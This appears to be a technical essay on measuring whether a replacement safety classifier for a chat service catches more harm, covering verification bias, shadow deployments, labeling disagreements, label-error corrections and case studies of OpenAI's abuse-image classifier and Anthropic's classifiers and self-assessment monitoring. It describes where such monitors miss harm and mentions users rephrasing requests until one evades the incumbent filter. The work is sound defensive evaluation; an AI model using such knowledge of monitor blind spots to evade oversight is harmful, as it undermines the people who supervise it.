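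Statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of an exercise stress test for heart disease. Doctors send some patients with a positive result for coronary angiography, but very few with a negative one, so accuracy figures from the checked patients alone are biased.

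Comparing classifiers only on exchanges that the incumbent flagged can make a better candidate look worse. Suppose the earlier candidate, with 92% recall and a 0.6% false-positive rate, catches 880 of the 900 harmful exchanges that the incumbent catches each day, and 40 of the 100 that the incumbent misses. The candidate then catches 920 harmful exchanges a day, 20 more than the incumbent. But if the operator tests both on harmful exchanges that the incumbent flagged in the past, the incumbent's measured recall is 100% by construction and the candidate's is 97.8%.

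Labeling the exchanges that either classifier flags makes the comparison fairer, but the operator still overestimates recall. Together the classifiers catch 940 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. If users report six of the other 60, the operator knows of 946 and calculates recalls of 95.1% and 97.3% instead of 90% and 92%.

*Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* (Glueck, Lamb and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the same design in cancer screening. Doctors take biopsies from people with a suspicious result on either test and rely on less sensitive follow-up for everyone else. In the paper's model, this strongly inflated recall. It could even make the worse test look better on the area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. At the fixed thresholds in the example above, the ranking does not change because both recalls have the same denominator.

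To estimate recall itself, the operator has to label unflagged exchanges too, but only about one in 10,000 of those is harmful. An operator who found one harmful exchange in a random sample of 10,000 would estimate 99 misses a day, with an exact 95% interval from 3 to 554. Even if the operator knew that the incumbent caught exactly 900 harmful exchanges a day, the interval for its recall would run from 62% to 99.7%.

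### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the candidate judges live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them, while the incumbent continues to protect the service. The procedure has six steps:

1. The operator fixes the margins, the length of the trial and the labeling rules, and sets the candidate's threshold on earlier traffic.
2. The service sends every exchange to both classifiers and logs their scores, verdicts and versions. It also logs the candidate's timeouts and errors, because in real use those exchanges would go unchecked or be refused.
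3. The operator sorts the exchanges into four groups: flagged by both classifiers, by the incumbent only, by the candidate only, and by neither.
4. It draws a random sample from each group that it wants to measure and records the sampling fraction.
5. Labelers judge the samples in mixed order, without seeing either classifier's verdict.
6. The operator divides the number of harmful exchanges found in each group by that group's sampling fraction, then calculates the differences and their intervals.

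Hiding the verdicts matters because labelers tend to agree with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for products that don't exist, acknowledges this weakness in its own labeling form, which showed the automatic judge's answer. Labelers are also more likely to miss harmful cases when such cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a field experiment that reduced these misses by giving labelers feedback on a balanced mix of cases and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

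Splitting users between the two classifiers is an alternative, but the groups may then differ in more than which classifier they get. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) describes a similar problem in a cervical cancer trial. Women assigned to a test that required a clinic visit withdrew more often than those who could take their own sample. The women who withdrew may have had a higher risk of disease, which would bias a comparison of the cases found in each group. On a chat service, a stricter classifier might drive some users away or make them rephrase their requests. A shadow deployment avoids this difference between groups because both classifiers judge the same exchanges.

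The incumbent still affects the data available for testing the candidate. If it blocks a request before the chat model answers, a candidate that judges whole exchanges has no answer to evaluate. Users who want harmful answers also rephrase their requests until one gets past the incumbent, so the log contains attacks selected for beating the incumbent. This makes the candidate look better than it would after users had adapted to the candidate.

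### Labeling only the disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) recommends labeling only the exchanges on which the old and new classifiers disagree, because the rest cancel out of the comparison. It reports that the classifiers agree on 80% to 99.9% of traffic in realistic updates. It also reports that a method that ignores the pairing of their outputs on each exchange needs more labels, in inverse proportion to the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 1% of traffic, such a method needs roughly 100 times as many.

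The operator can save more by labeling only a sample of the disagreements. Suppose a ten-day shadow deployment covers 10 million exchanges on the example service, with these results:

| Flagged by | Exchanges | Labeled | Confirmed harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent only | 15,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Candidate only | 25,000 | 3,000 | 48 | 400 |

The candidate caught an estimated 200 more harmful exchanges over the ten days, or 20 a day. If labelers confirm x₁ harms in a fraction g₁ of the incumbent-only flags, and x₂ in a fraction g₂ of the candidate-only flags, then

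extra catches = x₂/g₂ − x₁/g₁, with standard error √(x₂/g₂² + x₁/g₁²).

Here the fractions are 0.2 and 0.12, so the standard error is √(3,333 + 1,000), or about 66. The 95% interval is 71 to 329 extra catches, or 7 to 33 a day. This interval assumes that harmful exchanges are independent rare events, so it is too narrow if a few users send many similar attacks.

The 6,000 labels give about the same precision as a random sample of 1.4 million exchanges. The candidate raised exactly 10,000 more flags than the incumbent, and an estimated 200 of these were correct, so it raised about 9,800 more false alarms. That is about 49 false alarms for each extra catch, with a range of 29 to 140 across the confidence interval. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms could switch to the candidate based on this evidence, but one who considers it as bad as 50 would need more labels.

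The operator still can't tell from these labels how much harm both classifiers miss. If both miss the same 60 harmful exchanges a day, their recalls are 90% and 92%, but if both miss the same 1,060, their recalls are 45% and 46%. The operator would see the same disagreements in either case. Adding a sample of the exchanges that both flagged would give the ratio of the two recalls, here 920/900 or 1.02, but not either recall itself. Medical researchers use the same ratio in trials where only people with a positive test get a definitive diagnosis, as van de Ven and colleagues explain.

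Labeling only the items on which two classifiers disagree doesn't determine which has the higher F1 score either. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. Classifier A flags six items, and classifier B flags three of those six. Of the three that only A flags, one is positive. If the other three positives are among the four items that neither flags, A scores higher, with an F1 of 0.20 to B's 0. If they are the three that both flag, B scores higher, with 0.86 to A's 0.80.

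A few extra labels are often enough to resolve this. In 3,200 comparisons on batches of 500 items, including malware and network attacks, the classifiers disagreed on about 55 items per batch on average. With the best of three labeling orders, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed about 75 labels in total to choose a classifier whose F1 was within 0.01 of the better one's. The guarantee covers only that batch, not future traffic.

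### Sampling by score

The operator can estimate how much harm the classifiers miss by sampling high-scoring exchanges more heavily than low-scoring ones, then correcting for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest uses every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules.

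Each item has C views and a risk score s from Pinterest's existing safety models. The probability p of drawing it is proportional to

C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where ν and γ control how much views and scores matter, and the small number ε gives items with a score near zero some chance of selection. A language model labels each sampled item Y = 1 if it breaks the rule and Y = 0 if it doesn't. The estimated share of views that went to violating items is

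θ̂ = Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p).

Dividing by p, the item's chance of selection, corrects for the uneven sampling. An item with a tenth of the usual chance counts ten times as much when it is sampled, so the scores affect the precision of the estimate but don't bias it.

To calculate a 95% confidence interval, Dobi and colleagues compute r = C(Y − θ̂)/p for each of the m sampled items. The standard error of θ̂ is the standard deviation of the r values divided by both √m and the average of C/p, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of θ̂. They also report an effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a = C/p is each item's weight. The effective sample size equals m when all weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

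Over a year of daily runs, using the scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect changes of 5.0% to 6.5% in the weekly average, if daily errors are independent. The 5.0% figure is for the area with 10,000 labels a day. By the paper's approximation, that area's daily interval is about ±6.6% of the estimate, as narrow as a random sample with about 890 violating items would give. On the example service, a random sample would need about 890,000 exchanges to include that many. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence confidential, so we can't tell from these results how well the method works at a rate like 0.1%.

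The same sample can estimate recall for both classifiers. If F is 1 for flagged exchanges and 0 for the rest, and each exchange counts once, the estimate is Σ(YF/p)/Σ(Y/p). An operator who prefers a simpler design can use stratified sampling, dividing the scores into a few bands and taking a random sample from each.

### When one find changes the estimate

Score-based sampling helps much less with recall than with prevalence. Suppose the operator divides one day of traffic into three bands by the incumbent's score and labels 10,000 exchanges. The operator does not know how many exchanges in each band are harmful.

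| Score | Exchanges | Harmful | Labeled | Harmful ones found, on average | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,895 | 900 | 1,000 | 153 | 5.9 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 80 | 6,000 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Low | 974,105 | 20 | 3,000 | 0.06 | 325 |

About 94% of the time, the operator finds no harmful exchanges in the low band. If results in the other two bands are average, it then estimates 980 harmful exchanges and a recall of 92%. If it instead finds one harmful exchange in the low band, that one counts as 325 harmful exchanges, and the estimated recall drops to 69%.

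The usual interval is misleading when the sample from the low band contains no harmful exchanges, because the formula then assigns that band no uncertainty. By the rule of three, the band could contain up to 974 harmful exchanges, which would put recall at 46%. Over repeated samples, the low band accounts for about 96% of the variance in the estimated number of misses, even though it contains only a fifth of the misses.

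Moving labels from the middle band to the low band reduces the standard error of the estimated misses, even though most exchanges sampled from the low band contain no harm. The table allocates 9,000 labels to unflagged exchanges, which gives a standard error of about 82, compared with 105 for a simple random sample of 9,000 unflagged exchanges. Labeling 2,000 exchanges in the middle band and 7,000 in the low band would lower the standard error to 60. The share of harmful items in a sample is therefore a poor guide to how precisely the sample measures recall.

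Effective sample size can also mislead. By the formula that Dobi and colleagues use, the 10,000 labels in the table have an effective sample size of only about 3,200, because the weights are so uneven. Yet over repeated samples, these labels estimate prevalence as precisely as 89,000 random labels would, because most of the harm is in the band with small weights. The formula is useful for spotting uneven weights, but it doesn't measure precision for a rare harm that the scores predict well. Dobi and colleagues separately warn that a few heavily weighted items can sway a day's estimate. They keep those items for human checking and, for rare violations, pool the results over a week.

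In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) observed the same failure on real data. They labeled 2.5% of 142,404 card transactions to estimate the share that were fraudulent. The true share was about 0.16% (223 transactions). Three methods that used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label gave 95% intervals that contained the true share only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. With uniform random sampling, the intervals contained it 92% of the time.

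The model gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these transactions underestimated both the amount of fraud and the uncertainty. In all three methods, half of the selection probability came from uniform random sampling, so a modest amount of random sampling isn't enough of a safeguard at this prevalence.

On the seven other datasets, most of which had a higher share of positives, coverage was close to 95%. The new guided method gave wider intervals than uniform sampling on two of the seven. The operator can simulate its sampling plan on past labeled data before relying on the interval, but the simulation will be too optimistic if those labels came mainly from flagged exchanges.

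### When the labels are wrong

Sampling plans assume that the labels are right. Suppose a language model labels all 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it recognizes 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones, it labels 950 harmful exchanges and 9,990 harmless ones as harmful, so 91% of its "harmful" labels are wrong. The figure would still be 91% if the model recognized every harmful exchange. The same applies to human reviewers with these error rates.

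On test sets labeled by experts, Pinterest's language model was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, in relative terms. That overall accuracy figure doesn't give the model's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless content, the error rate that matters most when violations are rare.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers. Let a be the share of exchanges that the labeler marks as harmful, r its recall and f its false-positive rate. If the true prevalence is π, then a = rπ + f(1 − π), and solving for π gives

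π = (a − f)/(r − f).

In the example, a is 1.094%, and the correction recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%. But the operator has to estimate r and f from examples with trusted labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. With N machine-labeled exchanges and trusted labels for n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful examples, the variance is approximately

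[a(1 − a)/N + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + π²r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)².

At low prevalence, the middle term dominates. If the labeler wrongly marks 100 of 10,000 harmless examples, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from −0.11% to 0.31%, so the operator can't tell whether the traffic contains any harm. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true prevalence takes about 1.1 million harmless examples with trusted labels. Human reviewers who labeled a random sample without errors would need 100,000 examples to reach the same precision.

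Lee and colleagues show that, in large samples, the correction beats direct human labeling with the same number of human labels only if the machine is accurate enough. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, the machine's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.085%. They tested seven language models on a much less demanding task, matching human votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough even for that.

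The correction can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalog were negative because the estimate of the judge's errors used only three labels of one kind. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Its classifier wrongly marked 3 of 94 negative pairs, so any measured rate below 3.2% becomes zero.

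*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on transaction agents, describes a batch in which the labeler flagged nothing and the corrected rate was zero or below, although human review had confirmed 23 defects. The study also warns against combining measurements made on different units, such as using recall per defect type to correct a rate per conversation turn.

A second check reduces false marks. If another labeler with the same error rates rechecks the 10,940 exchanges marked as harmful, and its mistakes are independent of the first labeler's, about 1,000 stay marked and 10% of those are wrong. The recheck has to cover every exchange marked as harmful, whatever the classifiers decided. Some medical studies instead recheck only the cases where a new test disagrees with an imperfect reference. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, advises against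 this because it biases the estimates. Changing a disputed label can only improve the new test's score, and errors that the test and the reference share are not corrected.

Operators who only track trends may not need to correct the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues prefer to report the uncorrected rate and monitor the labeler's errors over time. If those errors stay constant, a change in the measured rate still reflects a change in harm, though in the example that change would be small compared with the number of false marks.

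### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels on a small random sample and uses machine labels on all the traffic to make the estimate more precise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

Ȳ + λ(ā_all − ā_sample),

where Ȳ is the share of the small sample that people label as harmful, ā_sample is the share of the same sample that the machine marks, and ā_all is the share it marks in all traffic. If the sample happens to contain fewer machine-marked exchanges than the traffic as a whole, the estimate moves up. The weight λ controls how far.

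A biased machine labeler doesn't bias this estimate, because its errors affect both machine shares equally on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this holds for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ never makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone. A poorly chosen λ can make it less precise. With the labeler in the example, which wrongly marks 1% of harmless exchanges, setting λ to 1 would increase the variance about tenfold, while the best value is about 0.09.

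Chen and colleagues show that machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. For yes-or-no labels, this works out as

R² = π(1 − π)(r − f)² / [a(1 − a)].

The table applies this to a labeler with 95% recall at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Labeler's false-positive rate | "Harmful" labels that are wrong | Human labels saved |
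|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 86% |

A labeler that does very well on a balanced test may therefore save almost no human labels on live traffic. It can save many more on disagreements, where harm is more common. In the shadow deployment above, about 1.5% of the disagreements were harmful, and the labeler with a 1% false-positive rate would save more than half of the human labels. This assumes that the labeler makes no more mistakes on disagreements than on other traffic, which is optimistic because disagreements are probably harder to judge.

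In the fraud data that Wu and colleagues used, prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling had 92% coverage, the same as uniform sampling without predictions. The 2.5% sample contained fewer than six fraudulent transactions on average, which may explain why even these intervals fell short of 95%. For rare harm, prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling is therefore safer than letting a model choose what to label, but the operator still has to find enough harmful examples.

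The human-labeled sample also has to represent the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if harm is more common in the sample than in the traffic, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid if the labeler's error rates are the same in both. An operator that oversampled harmful examples can therefore use the Rogan-Gladen correction, or reweight the sample to match the traffic if it knows the sampling probabilities. But if the harmless examples in the sample are unusually difficult, the operator will overestimate the labeler's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

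### A labeler that resembles one classifier

Label errors don't cancel when the operator compares two classifiers. In the shadow deployment, the candidate flagged more harmless exchanges than the incumbent. A labeler's errors would therefore overstate how many more harmful exchanges the candidate catches, even if its error rates were the same on exchanges flagged only by the candidate and those flagged only by the incumbent. The bias grows if the labeler resembles the candidate, perhaps because the same company trained both on similar data. The labeler will then tend to mark as harmful the harmless exchanges that the candidate flags.

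The table shows what the operator would conclude if a labeler with 95% recall judged all 40,000 disagreements and nobody corrected its labels.

| Harmful, incumbent only | Harmful, candidate only | False marks on harmless exchanges, incumbent only / candidate only | True change in daily catches | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 1% / 1% | +20 | +29 |
| 200 | 400 | 1% / 5% | +20 | +127 |
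| 400 | 200 | 1% / 5% | −20 | +90 |

In the last row, the candidate catches 20 fewer harmful exchanges a day, but the operator would measure a gain of 90. The labeler may also miss the same harm as the candidate, and would then count some of the incumbent's correct flags as false alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but both graders judged its answers less reliably. Applying one set of estimated error rates to both models made the more accurate model appear 33 points worse with one grader and 22 points worse with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly identified the more accurate model, but its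 estimates of the difference were about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends estimating r − f, the labeler's recall minus its false-positive rate, separately for each system and reporting the difference between systems with an interval. In a shadow deployment, the operator would do this for the incumbent-only and candidate-only exchanges. The operator should correct each group with its own human labels even if the difference appears small. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the intervals for the difference included zero, but using one correction for all systems still gave a false result.

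Choosing a labeler that works differently from both classifiers reduces the risk. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) similarly advises that classifiers used to check each other should not make mistakes for the same reasons. Sharing a supplier with a classifier doesn't always bias the labeler, though. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, but it underestimated the rate for that model by about as much (4.1 points) as for the other three (3.9 points). The operator can check for this bias by having people label a random sample from each group of disagreements.

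## Replacements with published figures from live use

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, and made it free for approved organizations. Companies can find known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints, so they need classifiers mainly to detect new images. OpenAI has said it runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, on uploads to its products. Thorn's classifier may be the existing tool that OpenAI compared with the new one.

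### Half the flags, about as many abusive images

OpenAI evaluated its new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on images that users had uploaded, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this follows from the other two figures, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as high.

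The drop in false alarms depends on the existing tool's precision, P. If both tools find the same number of abusive images, the new one raises (0.52 − P)/(1 − P) times as many false alarms as the existing one.

| Precision, existing tool | Precision, new classifier | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 25% | 48% | 64% |
| 40% | 77% | 80% |

Counting flags doesn't require labels, so OpenAI could measure the 48% precisely by running both tools on enough uploads. The number of abusive images is harder to measure because people have to confirm each one. Suppose reviewers confirmed 300 abusive images among each tool's flags, with 270 flagged by both. Each tool would have found 30 that the other missed, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their totals would be about ±15 images, or 5% of the existing tool's catches. With ten times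 as many images in the same proportions, the interval would be about ±1.6%.

Missing 5% of the abusive images could matter more than the reduction in flags. If the existing tool flags 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, and the new one flags 520, 95 of them abusive, the replacement avoids 475 false alarms and misses five more abusive images, or 95 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. An operator who considers a missed abuse image worse than 95 false alarms should keep the existing tool, or lower the new one's threshold and accept more flags. "Roughly the same number" is therefore strong support for the replacement only if the confirmed images rule out a loss of that size.

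If the two tools caught the same amount of abuse in the same uploads, they would have equal recall. As in a shadow deployment, however, both could still miss most of the abuse.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how it built and tested the classifier and has separate sections on the online evaluation and the choice of launch version. An operator should check whether OpenAI chose that version using the same uploads that produced the 48%. If it did, the estimate may be too favorable, as with any classifier chosen and evaluated on the same test set.

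### Three partners and three different measures

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At the video service invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

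These three percentages can't be compared. The result from fal is precision at a strict threshold. The share of cases that led to a ban depends partly on the company's rules and on how many flags it combines into one case. SafetyKit's result is recall for one kind of material. None of them shows whether a company would do better with this classifier than with its previous one.

The uncertainty in the published precision also depends on how many flags the reviewers checked. If fal confirmed 18 of 25 flags, the Wilson interval is 52% to 86%, and if it confirmed 180 of 250, the interval is 66% to 77%. Neither interval applies to a company with a different share of abusive uploads. On a service where abusive uploads were a tenth as common, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 20% instead of 72%.

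According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the model card explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic, and notes that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video. ROOST makes free moderation software and was OpenAI's partner for the launch, so it isn't neutral, but it also reports that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups.

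### Recall for different groups of children

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures by race. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other reported racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the share it missed in other groups.

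Detecting a gap this large takes few images. A test with 54 independent images in each of two groups would have 80% power to detect a difference between 61.3% and 84.5%, but smaller gaps would require far more images.

| Recall in the two groups | Gap | Images needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 84.5% and 61.3% | 23.2 points | 54 |
| 85% and 75% | 10 points | 248 |
| 85% and 80% | 5 points | 903 |
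| 85% and 83% | 2 points | 5,271 |

These numbers assume independent images, but one case can contain many images of the same child in the same room. With ten images per case and an intra-class correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, which raises the required sample from 54 images to 200. An operator would therefore need to know the number of cases in each group as well as the number of images.

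More images would not show whether the gap is as large among real uploads. The concern Rodriguez and colleagues raise depends on the test set being "true to life". OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted material from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports. Past cases may differ from uploads to a chatbot in image quality, age of the material or type of abuse.

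The race labels are estimates too. Random errors in them would mix the groups and make the measured gap smaller than the true one. But if dim images are both harder to classify and more likely to be tagged "Black", the measured gap would be too large. Having people label a sample for image quality would help separate these explanations.

A replacement tool can catch as many abusive images overall as the existing one but fewer from one group. Suppose that 10% of abusive uploads show Black children and that the existing tool catches 80% of those images. If the replacement caught only 61.3% of them, overall recall would fall by 1.9 points, but a gain of 2.1 points on all other images would cancel that loss. OpenAI would still find the same number of abusive images, but fewer of Black children. To rule this out, an operator needs both tools' verdicts on the same images from each group.

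Showing that the new tool is no worse than the old one for a group takes more images than showing a gap between groups. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a non-inferiority test needs about 300 abuse images of Black children if the tools disagree on 12% of them, and nearly 1,200 if their errors are unrelated. Testing five groups this way would need 1,500 to 6,000 images, all of which are illegal to possess without special authorization.

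Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers publish no model cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell from the 61.3% whether the new classifier is less fair than its competitors. Fewer than five classifiers for new abuse images are commercially available, according to an earlier article in Tech Policy Press, and the costs of switching are high. An operator that rejected OpenAI's classifier because of the published gap could end up with one with a larger, unpublished gap.

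### Refusals under Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's figures for its Constitutional Classifiers cover the other kind of error, refusing ordinary requests. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, and it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the Wilson interval for the increase is 0.24 to 0.59 points, or 2,400 to 5,900 extra refusals a day on the example service. However, a chat model can answer a request on one run and refuse it on another. If the guarded model alone refused 60 conversations and the unguarded model alone refused 41 others, the increase would still be 19, but the interval would run from just below zero to 0.77 points. An operator therefore needs both counts to judge how precise the estimated increase is.

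Cunningham and colleagues later reported rates for the four systems they compared in red-team trials. The first system is their own implementation of the previous generation.

| System | Share of production traffic | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers (increase in refusals) | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Previous generation, 2026 implementation | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
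| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production version | 0.050% | 500 |

The headline comparison is between the production version's 0.050% and the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%. Compared with the 0.073% for a newer implementation of the 2025 design, the fall is only 32%. The drop from 0.38% to 0.073% is between two versions of the old design, so about 93% of the total fall of 0.33 points can't be due to the new design. The production version also flags 39% more traffic than the two-stage system it replaced, although it costs far less to run.

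The 0.38% and 0.050% figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 0.38%, from 2025, is an increase in refusals, so it leaves out flagged conversations that the chat model would have refused anyway. The 0.050% counts the classifier's flags during a month-long shadow deployment, when flags didn't cause refusals. The 2025 classifiers also targeted only chemical weapons, while the later ones cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Both differences should make the newer system look worse, so the fall from the 2025 version is probably real. A difference in the unit of measurement could have the opposite effect, since a conversation with ten exchanges gives a classifier ten chances to flag it.

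Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much traffic each rate is based on, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. If the 0.050% came from 50 flags in 100,000 exchanges, the exact interval would be 0.037% to 0.066%. With 500 flags in a million, it would be 0.046% to 0.055%. If each system judges separate traffic, distinguishing 0.073% from 0.050% with 80% power takes about 183,000 exchanges per system, and distinguishing 0.050% from 0.036% takes about 344,000. A month of Claude's traffic probably exceeds both numbers, but the samples for the earlier systems may have been smaller. The intervals would also be wider if some users sent many similar requests.

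Even without labels, the flag rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Every false alarm is a flag, so a system that flags 0.050% of traffic can't wrongly flag more than about 0.050% of harmless exchanges. The false-positive rate could be much lower if many of the flags are correct. Labeling a random sample of 400 flags would give precision to within about 5 percentage points, which could then be used to estimate the false-positive rate. Flag rates don't measure recall, and Anthropic relied on the bounty programs and recorded attacks for that.

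Anthropic set two earlier systems, the previous generation and the exchange classifier, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but their rates on production traffic were lower, at 0.073% and 0.038%. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set for MTK erred in the other direction. Anthropic's error was safer for users, but it also meant that the exchange classifier had a higher threshold than the refusal budget required. Anthropic could have caught more attacks by lowering that threshold until the classifier flagged 0.1% of live traffic.

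### A chat model that assesses its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used another method, which reviews conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes it. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for its assessment.

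The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and its calculations are still in memory. It adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026). The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 added 23.7%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with written instructions, used in place of human reference labels, so the 78% is a rate of agreement with that model. It would equal recall only if the stronger classifier flagged every harmful conversation and no harmless one.

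Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of these and 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the same 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. At worst, those 780 include all 200 harmless conversations and self-assessment catches only 580 harmful ones, for a recall of 58%. At best, all 780 are harmful and self-assessment also catches the 200 harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed, for a recall of 98%. The stronger classifier's recall is 80%, so the 78% agreement rate doesn't show which of the two catches more harmful conversations.

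The self-assessment and the reference classifier could easily share mistakes. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained the self-assessment on examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier uses a similar model and the same written rules, this training directly encourages the self-assessment to agree with it, including on its errors. But Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If that misuse had been in the test and the reference classifier had missed it, correct flags would have counted as false positives.

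An operator could resolve this by having people label random samples of the same four groups as in a shadow deployment. For the high-priority cases, 94% agreement has a confidence interval of 84% to 98% if it comes from 50 conversations, and 92% to 96% if it comes from 500.

Self-assessment also makes the classifier depend on the chat model. 凤凰网 reported a test of four model sizes in which recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. An operator that used this method and switched to a smaller, cheaper chat model would also be replacing its safety classifier, and could lose most of its recall. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on those harms barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. The ability to detect unfamiliar harm therefore seems to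 come largely from the chat model, which is another reason to repeat the test whenever that model changes.

### Why 1% is acceptable for monitoring

A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking. The example service would refuse 9,990 harmless exchanges a day, about 20 times the total number of flags, correct or false, that the production version of the Constitutional Classifiers would raise. In monitoring, users whose exchanges are falsely flagged still get their answers. If the 78% were true recall, 780 of the 10,770 daily flags would be correct, a precision of about 7%.

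Reviewers don't have to read all of these, because Anthropic groups the flags by organization each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. If the threshold were three flags and errors were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations a day would reach it by chance about once in 1,000 days. An account with five harmful conversations among its 20 would reach it on about 93% of days. Grouping therefore removes most false alarms while keeping most abusive accounts.

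Two kinds of harmless account would still cause problems. A novelist who writes about crime or a security researcher may be falsely flagged repeatedly, because the errors in one account have the same cause. A business customer with 100,000 conversations a day would get about 1,000 false flags a day, so for large accounts the rule has to use the share of flagged conversations or their priority. Large accounts are worth this effort, since 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

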